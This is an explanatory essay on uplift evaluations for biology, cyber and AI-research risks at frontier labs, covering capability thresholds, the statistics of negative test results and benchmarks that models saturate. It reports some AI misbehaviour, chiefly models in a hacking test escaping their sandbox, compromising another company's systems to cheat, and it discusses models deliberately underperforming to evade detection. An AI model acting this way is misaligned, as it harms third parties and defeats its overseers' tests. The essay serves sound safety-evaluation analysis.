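# Biology, cyber and AI-research uplift evaluations, and why their results are weak evidence of safety

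## What do uplift evaluations measure, and what decisions rest on them?

Uplift evaluations test whether an AI model would make it easier for people to cause a catastrophe. They concentrate on three abilities: helping someone build a biological weapon, attacking computer systems, and speeding up AI research. The first two are dangers of misuse. AI research is included because a model that speeds up the development of its successors could bring new dangers faster than developers can find and contain them.

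OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run such tests on their own models during development and before release. Outside groups run some too, including the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks. Each of the three companies has published a safety policy that commits it to stronger safeguards when a model reaches certain levels of ability, called capability thresholds. A test result can therefore affect whether a company releases a model, with what restrictions, and sometimes whether it continues work on the model.

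### Capability, uplift and risk

Capability is what a model can do by itself on a given task. Uplift is how much better a person or team does at a task with the model than with the resources they would otherwise have. Risk combines the probability of harm with its size.

The uplift a tool provides depends on what its user could do without it. Suppose a machine opens any household lock in ten seconds. A master locksmith could open the same locks in thirty, so the machine only saves them time. A badly written guide whose method works on one lock in three is much worse at picking locks than the machine, but it adds much more for a beginner who could not open any. If the beginner already owns a crowbar, though, the guide adds almost nothing. Whether burglaries increase also depends on how many people want to burgle and how many houses have alarms.

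Written out for one person and one task:

uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success without it)

Uplift is 1 − 1 for the locksmith and 1/3 − 0 for the beginner. Both probabilities depend on the person, so a model has no single uplift and may help novices a lot but experts hardly at all. Expected harm is the chance of success multiplied by the number of attempts and the damage each success does. A small absolute gain can therefore matter a lot. For example, raising the chance of mass death from one in a thousand to one in a hundred multiplies the expected deaths by ten.

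"Without the model" also needs a definition, and the companies have chosen different ones. For biology, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses a baseline of unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses a world without generative AI. For novel weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Fixing the baseline in the past helps evaluations detect gradual increases in risk. If each new release were compared with last year's model, each might add only a little, and none would ever look dangerous. However, with a past baseline, a model can cross a threshold and still add nothing to what a competitor's product already offers. Google accounts for this later, when it considers other public models in deciding whether its safeguards suffice.

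### From a test score to a probability of harm

To test whether a model could help with a biological attack, evaluators use proxy tasks, which are safer or cheaper than the dangerous task they stand in for. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual procedure. Evaluators list the ways a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks for them, try to get the model to do the tasks, and trigger some action, such as withholding release, if it succeeds. If it fails, the developer infers that the model probably lacks the dangerous capability and is safe to deploy. Barnett and Thiergart call this an implicit assumption, but Google has made it explicit. It considers a model that reaches none of its thresholds an acceptable risk because the model "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to severe harm.

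Estimating the probability of harm from an evaluation score takes three inferences: from the score to a real capability, from the capability to uplift for some actor, and from the uplift to a probability of harm. Any of these inferences can be wrong.

A score fairly measures a model's capability only if the evaluators got the model's best work out of it. Researchers call this elicitation, and it covers prompts, tools, computing budget and further training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September, describes its results as a lower bound for this reason. Refusals can lower a score. On 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical obstacles to making a biological weapon, Astra scored 63%, but it scored 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal and evasive answer as correct. The company treats 80% as a warning sign, so whether Astra reached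 that level depended on how OpenAI graded those responses.

Scores can also be too high. Astra got full marks on ExploitBench, a test built from known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. In one task, it could not exploit the assigned flaw, but it recalled a different published flaw and exploited that instead. OpenAI suspects that contamination, meaning earlier exposure to the answers or close variants of them, inflated the result.

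Inferring uplift from a model's capability requires a claim about what holds the actor back. OpenAI hypothesizes that one of the main obstacles for a would-be attacker is hands-on laboratory skill, especially troubleshooting and the tacit knowledge that scientists rarely write down, and it has built its tests for novices around this idea. If the real obstacle were obtaining materials, a high score would be much weaker evidence of uplift. The actor must also be able to use the model's help, which includes noticing its mistakes.

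Barnett and Thiergart argue that failing a proxy task is reassuring only if success at the proxy is necessary for success at the dangerous task. If there is another way to do the dangerous task, failing the proxy shows little. They think evaluators could perhaps defend this condition for human misuse, given deep enough knowledge of the field. They see no clear way to defend it for AI systems acting on their own, because such systems may find routes no human would take. Passing the proxy is cause for alarm only if someone who passes can also manage most of the rest of the dangerous task. A proxy can meet the first condition without meeting the second. Reading road signs, for example, is close to necessary for driving across a foreign city, but it doesn't show that someone can drive.

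The step from uplift to harm depends least on testing the model. It also depends on how many people would try to cause harm, whether they could get equipment, whether anyone would catch them, and how well the company's safeguards hold. When Google assesses the risk that remains after safeguards, it may consider factors such as how hard the safeguards are to get round, how widely it will release the model, and how often people have attempted this kind of misuse before. Evaluators also need to have thought of the right threats, because a model can fail every test they run and still be dangerous in a way they didn't test for.

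### Five kinds of evidence

Question benchmarks are the cheapest evidence to collect, and developers can rerun them on every new model. A typical one, SecureBio's virology test, has 322 questions. Each describes a laboratory problem followed by four to ten statements, and a response earns credit only if it picks out exactly the true ones. Random guessing would succeed at best about one time in fifteen. To interpret the scores, developers collect expert baselines, the results of human specialists on the same questions. On this test, 36 virologists averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's indicative threshold is 31%, roughly the 80th percentile of those experts. It treats that score as a sign that a model may have reached a capability threshold.

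A model that beats this baseline is better than most virologists at these questions. This result compares a model with experts, whereas uplift compares the same person's performance with and without the model. A novice using the model still has to know what to ask and do the lab work by hand.

Evaluators can instead give the model tools and a computer and have it do a whole task alone. Cybersecurity suits this well because a program can check the result. In ExploitBench, the grader checks for 16 achievements, from reaching the faulty code to running arbitrary commands on the machine. In a cyber range, the model attempts a complete attack on a simulated network.

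Biology is more awkward. One of OpenAI's proxies for expert-level virus design uses unpublished measurements of how readily three bat coronaviruses enter cells through the receptors of different mammals. The model must predict measurements that the evaluators have held back. The original experimenters introduced no new mutations and used particles that cannot reproduce, and OpenAI acknowledges that the task is less relevant to the threat than the design problem it represents. Astra scored 0.42 against an indicative threshold of 0.75. (No expert baseline fixes that figure. OpenAI chose it after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside specialists, and it describes the choice as difficult.)

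A model trained to refuse dangerous requests may score low because it refuses questions it could answer. OpenAI therefore also tested a helpful-only model, which was not trained to refuse. It scored 0.45, so refusals do not explain the shortfall, though weak elicitation still could.

Only trials with people measure performance both with and without the model. In a randomized controlled trial, researchers assign participants by chance to work with or without the model and compare the results. OpenAI gives such trials considerable weight, and notes that further laboratory studies of uplift may overturn its current judgement about Astra's biological abilities. But the trials are slow and expensive, and because the real tasks are dangerous, participants work on harmless substitutes, so these trials still rely on proxies.

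In expert probing, specialists work without a fixed script. They question the model, attack something with its help, or go through its answers by hand. OpenAI staff tested Astra against hardened browsers and operating systems, and the outside company Irregular tested it further. Probing can also correct a score. On a SecureBio test about evading biosecurity screening, Astra's helpful-only version produced the first response to earn full credit on both of the test's criteria. SecureBio's experts then read the response, raised doubts about its efficiency and reliability, and left open whether it would work in practice.

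Finally, developers can study real use through monitoring, incident reports and, for AI research, the pace of their own work. Google reasons that tests of a model's hacking or weapons abilities need a margin of caution, because attackers may put far more effort into drawing those abilities out than the testers did. But it does not expect anyone to put much more effort into AI research than it does itself, so it considers the acceleration it observes in its own work direct evidence of what the model can do.

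### The thresholds in force

OpenAI has two levels in each domain. High means that a model significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, which the company defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Critical means that a model introduces a new kind of threat without ready precedent. The framework that sets these levels dates from April 2025. OpenAI (2026) reaffirmed it in May 2026 as the foundation of the company's approach, then announced in August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it would revise the framework.

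In biology, a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it gives meaningful help to novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to create a novel threat comparable to a new agent in the most dangerous class listed by the US Centers for Disease Control. It also reaches Critical if, when connected to laboratory equipment, it can complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention.

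Anthropic draws a similar line between known and novel weapons but assumes different actors. Its threshold for non-novel weapons is significant help to people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree. Its threshold for novel weapons concerns those whose consequences could match or exceed those of COVID-19, and assumes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes. A model crosses that threshold if it can replace the world-leading specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred, whom the team would otherwise have to recruit. Google does not separate known from novel agents. Its threshold, which also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, is uplift to actors with low to medium resources that results in additional expected harm "at severe scale". Because this threshold is defined by expected harm, a capability test alone cannot show whether a model has crossed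 it. In April 2026, Google added a lower level for attacks that cause significant but not severe harm.

For cyberattacks, a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it can automate complete operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. It reaches Critical if it can develop working exploits for previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and execute novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. These definitions don't mention a human attacker, so they are closer to measuring capability than uplift. Google has a single cyber threshold, which is again uplift that adds expected harm at severe scale. Anthropic has thresholds for weapons, misaligned AI systems and automated research, but none specific to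 cyberattacks.

The research thresholds compare a model with the developer's own staff, or with the speed of progress.

- OpenAI's High level is an effect equal to giving every one of its researchers a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to 2024. Critical is fully automated AI research. The sign of it is either a superhuman research agent or a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.
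- Anthropic's threshold is met if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It is also met if the company observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation, with further acceleration likely.
- Google has one level for a model whose use has already made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates, and another for a model that can do the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities, at roughly equal cost.

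Doubling the rate of progress is a more demanding standard than it may sound. If a normal year multiplies effective computing power by 9, Anthropic's example of a doubled year multiplies it by 81. Doubling each researcher's output would not necessarily produce that much progress.

### What crossing a threshold triggers

None of these thresholds is a test score, so someone has to judge whether a model's scores show that it has crossed one. OpenAI uses its indicative thresholds as a guide. Astra exceeded three of the four for novice-level biology, and the company treats it as High as a precaution. Google sets alert thresholds that a model is meant to reach before the real one, and reaching an alert threshold leads to a closer assessment and a response plan. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations it will base the decision on. The judgement is also getting harder. Anthropic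 (2026) concluded in February that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI-research threshold then in force, but said that ruling this out required more subjective assessments than it would like.

OpenAI may still sell a model that reaches High in biology or cyber, once the company has strong enough security and safeguards against misuse. High cyber ability also requires protection against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. High in AI research requires only tighter security. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI's policy is to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. One model, Astra, has reached Critical, in cyber. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and OpenAI paused only the internal work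 on the model that did not meet new security requirements. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, and the company released the model two days later.

Before Google releases a model that has reached one of its main thresholds, it requires a safety case, which is an argument with evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. This requirement covers only external release for weapons and cyber, but also covers high-risk use inside the company for AI research. Google also recommends a level of protection against model theft, with the highest level for full automation of research. It may accept weaker protection if comparable public models are no better protected.

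Anthropic's commitments are looser than they once were. For known weapons, it will maintain its existing protections, including automated filters on dangerous conversations, access controls and security measures. For novel weapons, it will extend protections at least as strong to more kinds of use. For automated research, it plans comprehensive logging of its AI development, systematic checks of model behaviour, and published risk reports with outside review. Anthropic also recommends that all AI developers make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm has not become significantly more likely, but it does not commit to following its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the earlier policy had presented some of them as unilateral commitments.

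The domains differ a good deal in how near a test can come to the harmful act:

| Domain | Who acts | What evaluators test | How they check success | Distance from the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | A novice with a known agent, or experts with a novel one | Laboratory knowledge, troubleshooting, biological prediction; sometimes people's work at the bench | Expert answer keys, held-back laboratory data, experimental results | Far: harmless substitutes replace the agent, and most tests leave out the physical work |
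| Cyber | An attacker using the model, or the model alone | Finding and exploiting software flaws; attacks on simulated networks | Mostly by program: the exploit runs or it does not | Near: the technical act is much the same, but the victim is a test system |
| AI research | The developer's own staff and models | Research and engineering tasks; the company's rate of progress | Task scores, comparison with staff, measures of progress | Near to the work itself, far from any harm that faster progress might cause |

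## How much does a failed test prove?

Finding a lost key in a house proves that it was there. Searching and not finding it tells you less, and how much less depends on how thorough the search was. Ten minutes of looking in the kitchen proves very little, while a search that includes taking up the floorboards proves much more.

Tests for dangerous capabilities have the same asymmetry. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a success sets a lower bound on what a model can do, but a failure sets no upper bound. Someone may later get the model to do the task with better prompts, more tools or further training, and nobody has a principled way to tell how close an evaluator came to the model's best possible performance. Barnett and Thiergart consider this a basic limit of judging a model by its observed behaviour, one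 that more thorough testing won't remove.

They conclude that a failure is not, on its own, strong evidence that a model lacks a capability. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the test was to reveal the capability if the model had it. If a dangerous model would almost certainly have succeeded, a failure is good evidence that the model isn't dangerous.

### What a negative result is worth

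Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a negative result lowers the probability that a model is dangerous. Suppose 300 of 1,000 models have some dangerous capability. A test detects the capability in 80% of those 300 and raises a false alarm on 5% of the other 700. It therefore misses 60 dangerous models and correctly gives 665 harmless ones a negative result. Of the 725 models with negative results, 60 are dangerous, so a negative result lowers the probability of danger from 30% to about 8%.

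Now suppose the test detects only 30% of the dangerous models and misses the other 210. Of the 875 models that test negative, 210 (24%) are then dangerous, so the developer learns little from a negative result.

A positive result from this weak test would still raise the probability of danger to 72%, because the test would flag 90 dangerous models and 35 harmless ones. A positive result is therefore stronger evidence than a negative one when a test often misses dangerous models and rarely flags harmless ones, but this isn't true of every test. If the test detected 99% of dangerous models, a negative result would leave less than a 0.5% probability of danger.

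The general rule is:

odds after a negative result = odds before × (1 − detection rate) / (1 − false-alarm rate)

The starting odds matter too. If 80% of the models were dangerous to begin with, a negative result on the better test would still leave a 46% chance that the model was dangerous. As models improve and danger becomes more plausible before testing, the same negative result is less reassuring.

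To use the rule, evaluators need to know the detection rate. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, recommends measuring it with a positive control, a reference model known to have the capability. Evaluators run their whole procedure on this model repeatedly and count how often they detect the capability. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report the rate. The control also has to resemble the model under test. If the model under test deliberately underperforms, the procedure will miss its abilities more often than it missed the control's.

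How much a failed test proves also depends on the false-alarm rate. With proxy tasks, a false alarm occurs when a model does the proxy but couldn't do the dangerous task. Kaur invents a procedure that gives a positive result for 90% of dangerous models and 85% of harmless ones. Five independent negative results from it shift the odds less than one negative result from a procedure with rates of 90% and 10%. When nearly every model passes a test, a pass is weak evidence of danger, and a failure is weak evidence of safety because harmless models fail almost as rarely as dangerous ones.

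Barnett and Thiergart accept that negative results could be useful against misuse. Evaluators only have to find what an attacker would find, and against amateurs they have advantages such as helpful-only models and the ability to train a model further on dangerous tasks. Those advantages disappear if someone steals the model or its developer publishes it, and a state may put in more skill and money than the evaluators did. The comparison is harder still for an AI system acting on its own, because it may use abilities that no human managed to draw out. Barnett and Thiergart also think it extremely likely that the tests of 2024 missed important threats or failed to draw out the models' best performance.

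### Zero successes in n trials

Many evaluations run a task several times, and a model that never succeeds gives evidence about its success rate. Suppose the true rate is p and the trials are independent. The chance of one failure is 1 − p, so the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that remains plausible, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

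When all n trials fail, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is very close to 3/n for more than a few dozen trials, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out this "rule of three" for medical studies in 1983. Ten failures leave rates of up to 26% plausible, 60 failures leave 5%, and 300 leave 1%. Any rate above the bound would have produced at least one success in more than 95% of such test series. This doesn't mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of lying below the bound.

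A 1% success rate can still be dangerous, because an attacker can try more than once. The chance of at least one success in 100 independent tries is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

| Trials, all failures | Highest success rate still plausible | Chance of at least one success in 100 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Over 99.9% |
| 60 | 5% | 99% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |
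| 6,000 | 0.05% | 5% |

To conclude that the attacker's chance of success is below 5%, evaluators need nearly 60 failed trials for every try the attacker will make. The number of tries to allow for depends on the domain. Someone attacking software can often try again within minutes and see at once whether the attack worked. In a laboratory, a try may take weeks and use up materials, and a novice may be unable to tell a success from a failure. Additional tries also help little if the attacker fails for the same reason every time.

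How much a clean record proves depends on how many successes a dangerous model would have produced. Kaur calculates this for AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests. Kaur counts harmful responses, which depend on refusals as well as ability, but the same arithmetic applies to tests of ability. Suppose an unsafe model gives a harmful response 1% of the time and an acceptable model does so 0.5% of the time. The unsafe model should then give about five harmful responses on the whole set, and seeing none cuts the odds that the tested model is unsafe by a factor of about 14. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, even the unsafe model will often give none, and the same clean record cuts the odds by less than a quarter.

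For a rate of one in 100,000, cutting the odds tenfold would take about 460,000 independent prompts. Kaur assumes a developer could feasibly run at most 100,000, and concludes that, for harms this rare, developers should stop enlarging their benchmarks and find other evidence. Kaur doesn't claim that help with biological weapons or any other specific danger is that rare, because nobody has measured the rates well.

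### Why 300 runs are seldom 300 trials

These figures assume independent trials, but repeated runs of one task usually aren't independent. If a model fails because it lacks one fact, it will probably fail the next run for the same reason, but it might succeed at a different attack that doesn't need that fact.

Survey statisticians handle this with a design effect, which Kaur applies to AI tests. If each task has m runs, and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task, the effective number of trials is:

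n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Suppose a model attempts 12 tasks 25 times each and fails all 300 runs. If the runs are independent, its highest plausible success rate is 1%. If runs of the same task have a correlation of 0.1, the 300 runs are equivalent to about 88 independent trials, and the bound rises to about 3%. With a correlation of 0.5, they are equivalent to 23 trials and the bound is about 12%. If every run of a task always gives the same result, there are effectively 12 trials and the bound is 22%. Kaur warns that putting the reduced number into the formula is only an approximation. A record with no successes also can't show how strong the correlation is, so evaluators have to estimate it from other models or easier tasks.

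Expert probing has the same problem, but worse. A specialist who asks a model a hundred questions, choosing each based on the last answer, has run one trial by Kaur's count. A second trial would require a different specialist to start again with no knowledge of the first attempt.

Even 300 different tasks would support a statistical claim only about the collection they came from. Pollsters can draw a random sample of voters because they have something close to a full list, but nobody has a list of all the ways to attack a hospital network or all the problems that would come up in making a pathogen. Evaluators instead choose tasks they can think of, build and grade. Without some argument that these tasks resemble the dangerous ones, evaluators can't use a model's failure on all of them to put a limit on what it could do elsewhere.

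### Putting the burden of proof on absence

An ordinary significance test assumes there is no effect and checks whether the data contradict that assumption. This is a bad way to establish safety, because a small enough study will almost never detect an effect, even if one exists. A developer could run three trials, find no significant sign of danger and report that.

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, 2026) reverses the test's starting assumption. Evaluators first set a safety threshold, p₀, the lowest success rate they would consider dangerous. They then assume that the model's true rate is at least p₀, and reject that assumption only if the model succeeds so rarely that the result would be unlikely at that rate. With this method, a developer that tests too little cannot claim that the model is safe.

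With a threshold of 5% and the usual 5% risk of error, evaluators need at least 59 trials without a success to declare the capability absent. If the model succeeds once, they need 93 trials in total. A model with a true rate of 1% should be cleared, but it has only a 55% chance of getting through 59 trials without a success. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi therefore derive power curves, which give the chance that a test of a given size will clear a model whose true rate is below the threshold.

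They also propose saving trials with a sequential probability ratio test. After every trial, evaluators compare how likely the results so far would be at a dangerous rate and at a safe one, and they stop once the ratio of the two likelihoods is high or low enough. When the capability is absent, this takes up to 40% fewer trials on average for the same guarantees.

Testing for many capabilities also raises the chance of wrongly clearing at least one. If a model had 20 dangerous capabilities and each test independently had a 5% chance of wrongly clearing it, there would be a 64% chance of at least one such mistake. The Bonferroni correction, one of the paper's remedies, divides the permitted error among the tests. With 20 capabilities and a total permitted error of 5%, clearing each capability would take 117 straight failures instead of 59.

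*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), a paper on how to run uplift studies with people, recommends lenient corrections because strict ones can hide real risks. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi recommend strict corrections, but both recommendations make a danger harder to overlook because the starting assumptions differ. Uplift researchers usually start by assuming that the model makes no difference, so a strict correction makes uplift harder to detect. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi assume that the capability is present, so a strict correction makes safety harder to claim. For uplift studies that find nothing significant, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends equivalence tests, in which researchers may call a model safe only if the data exclude any effect larger than a limit they set beforehand. It also recommends enough participants for a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter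 for safety.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their method to published data and found that several widely cited reports of missing capabilities had too few trials to support the policy claims attached to them. I expect this to be common for expensive tests. The journalist Ana Maria Constantin reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) that the model completed a simulated network attack in all 12 of its runs.

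 Had it failed all 12, success rates of up to 22% would have remained plausible, even with fully independent runs.

The method also needs a number for p₀, and the companies' policies don't give one. "Meaningful help to novices" doesn't specify whether the success rate should be 5% or 0.5%, and choosing the lower figure raises the required number of failures from 59 to 598. The method assumes that trials are independent, and it bounds the success rate only on the tasks that evaluators chose, with the prompts and tools they used.

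### Assumptions that more trials cannot check

Barnett and Thiergart's *Declare and Justify* identifies three assumptions that have little to do with sample size: evaluators have thought of every important threat, their proxy tasks are necessary steps towards the harm, and warning signs appear early enough to act on. Each assumption holds only in some cases.

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models had escaped the isolated environment in which it was testing their hacking abilities. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts how the models exploited a previously unknown vulnerability, reached the internet and compromised systems at another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. A list of threats that covered only what criminals might do with a released model would have missed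 this, because no attacker took part and the test itself caused the harm before anyone could use its score to make a decision.

Evaluators can sometimes exclude a whole class of threats without listing its members. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) gives the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Its architecture and training data alone show that it can't process audio, which rules out every threat that requires listening, including threats nobody has imagined. *Safety Cases* (2024) considers GPT-2 unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but argues that inability is a cautious basis for safety only when a model is far from having dangerous capabilities, since people may improve it after its release. That gap shrinks as AI advances. A system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities on any reasonable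 list.

Some proxies test a step that is necessary almost by definition. For example, a model can't exploit a particular software flaw without reaching the code that contains it. But an attacker usually wants to get into the system and doesn't care which flaw makes that possible, so a model that can't reach one flaw may still succeed through another. In one ExploitBench task, GPT-6 Astra couldn't exploit its assigned flaw and used a different one.

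Results from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) support the same conclusion. Its older cyber ranges contain planned chains of vulnerabilities, but its hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models still got through, using unplanned routes. If evaluators had tested only the steps they had in mind, the models could have failed despite having this ability.

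Developers hope that a model will acquire some easier, measurable ability before the dangerous one, giving them early warning and time to prepare. Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways this can fail. The gap between the two abilities may be shorter than the interval between tests, or a single improvement, such as a better training method, may produce both at once.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, model the delay mathematically. They place dangers on a single scale of severity and take the most severe ability that testers have detected as the estimate of how dangerous a model is. In their model, tests never raise false alarms, so the estimate can be too low but never too high. If test sensitivity is a constant k, and a model has passed a threshold by a distance d, the chance that testers have detected the crossing is:

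1 − e^(−kd)

At the moment of crossing, d and the chance of detection are both zero. The chance reaches 50% when d is about 0.7/k, and 95% when d is about 3/k. More sensitive tests shorten the delay, but only perfect ones would remove it. Bova and his co-authors recommend dividing effort between tests near the current estimate and tests for much more severe dangers, so that a sudden jump doesn't go unnoticed for long. In practice, k is hard to estimate, and real dangers may not fit on one scale.

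On the Zero Energy test, OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while both Astra models succeeded in every completed run. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected the test to remain unsolved "for a lot longer". A developer who relied on Sol's failures would have had no warning from this test that the Astra models would succeed.

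Other tests did give some warning. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also shows that Sol already had some success at finding unknown flaws in real systems, scoring 14% on Easy challenges, 15% on Medium and 17% on Hard. Astra scored 63%, 30% and 39%. Sol's scores don't fall as the challenges get harder, which casts doubt on using easy tasks as an early warning for hard ones. Neither model solved an Elite challenge, but given Sol's record on Zero Energy, that isn't very reassuring.

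The pace of progress is hard to forecast. AISI estimates the length of tasks that AI models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models then surpassed the earlier projections. Suppose a dangerous ability requires tasks four times as long as the warning sign does. At the slower pace, developers would have 16 months between the two, so a yearly test would fall within that period, but at the faster pace they would have a little over nine months, so a yearly test could miss it.

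Tests have given better early warning about other models than about other tasks. Companies keep the weights of their best models private, and models that anyone can download reach similar abilities later. Testing a private model therefore shows what will soon be available without enforceable safeguards. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that AISI estimates the delay in cyber at four to seven months, down from six to ten. AISI cautions that this estimate doesn't predict whether downloadable models will match more recent jumps, such as Claude Mythos Preview's.

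## What do biology tests show now that models outscore experts?

For a while, developers were somewhat reassured that their models were worse than virologists at solving laboratory problems. OpenAI considers troubleshooting one of the main obstacles for a novice. A beginner can follow a written protocol, but when the cells die or the virus fails to grow, working out why usually takes experience. A model worse at this than a specialist couldn't fully replace the specialist the beginner lacked.

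This argument was never conclusive, since even a mediocre model can help someone who can't consult an expert. But while experts outscored models, a model could get a low score, which was some evidence of safety.

### How models overtook virologists

SecureBio published the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) with the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, in April 2025. Virologists who had PhDs or were studying for them wrote and reviewed the questions, which cover isolating viruses, altering their genes, growing tissue and finding out why an experiment failed. Some questions include an image to interpret. SecureBio says the questions focus on methods with both peaceful and harmful uses and leave out overtly hazardous material.

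Because the marking is all-or-nothing, someone who judges each of six statements correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors, will earn credit for only about 26% of sets. This helps explain why the virologists averaged only 22.1%, even with internet access and questions from their own specialities.

OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the test. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, a post announcing the test, reported that o3 did better than 94% of the virologists on questions in their own fields, and that public models had passed the experts many months before the test could confirm it. Cai (2025), in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, puts the older GPT-4o level with the median virologist. The test therefore came too late to warn that models were about to pass the experts. The OECD listed the result in a database of AI incidents and hazards as *AI Outperforms Virologists,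 Raising Bioweapon Concerns* (2025).

Scores have kept rising. SecureBio measured 52.0% for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, 57.8% for GPT-6 Astra, and about 61% for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November. GPT-5.5 was the first OpenAI model to beat every expert who had taken the test, though Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had already done so. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scores about the same as GPT-6.2 Astra.

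The expert baselines in these comparisons are less reliable than they appear. SecureBio's experts often answer only some of the questions. On another of its tests, the only expert GPT-5.5 did not beat had answered just two. The virologists also worked alone, whereas members of a real laboratory can pool their knowledge. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* (2025) describes a $37,000 grant to measure how groups of experts perform. A group would probably score higher, but the models' lead over individuals is now large.

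### TroubleshootingBench

Many laboratory protocols are public, so a model's training data may contain answers to questions about them. OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench to avoid this. OpenAI had scientists with PhDs in virology, genetics, microbiology or protein engineering write down procedures they had used. If they had adapted a procedure from a publication, they had to change at least several steps significantly. The scientists then introduced realistic mistakes, such as the wrong way of breaking up a sample, and described the failed result. The model has to identify the mistake and explain how to fix it.

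After independent experts reviewed the material, OpenAI had 156 questions, three for each of 52 protocols. Twelve other PhD scientists took the test, and OpenAI set its indicative threshold at their 80th percentile, 36.4%. A sample of twelve gives only a rough estimate of the 80th percentile for such scientists. If the twelve were chosen at random, there would be a 7% chance (0.8¹²) that all of them scored below the true value.

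GPT-6 Astra scored 48.4%, or 63.5% when OpenAI counted refusals as correct. On its own question tests, SecureBio leaves out refused questions. That method would give Astra about 57%, assuming the 48.4% score gave no credit for refusals. All three scores are above the threshold.

Each way of scoring refusals can mislead. If refusals count as correct, a model that refuses everything gets 100%, and training a model to refuse more raises its score. OpenAI says that Astra refused notably more than earlier models on some of these tests, and attributes most of the large jumps in Astra's scores to safety training. Leaving refusals out avoids this problem, but the questions the model answers may be unrepresentative. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions on SecureBio's test on dangerous human pathogens and outscored GPT-5.5 on the few it answered.

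Refusals can also be hard to identify. In one protein-design task, SecureBio found a statement of refusal in every GPT-5.5 run, but some of those runs still earned marks because the model went on to research an "alternative" that met many of the criteria for the original task. Counting such responses as failures understates what a user could get from them. The cleanest solution is to test a helpful-only model, as OpenAI does for several of its harder biology tests.

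Astra scored below the experts on one of OpenAI's four novice-level tests, ProtocolQA Open-Ended. Its 108 questions are about well-known published procedures with glaring errors deliberately added. The 80th percentile score among 19 PhD scientists was 54%, while Astra scored 41.4%, or 45.4% with refusals counted as correct. This is odd, because obvious errors in published procedures would seem easier for a model to troubleshoot than subtle errors in private ones. Grading could be part of the reason, since a short answer may propose a sensible fix that isn't in the answer key. Whether a model outscores experts therefore depends on the test, even among troubleshooting tests.

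### What saturation removes

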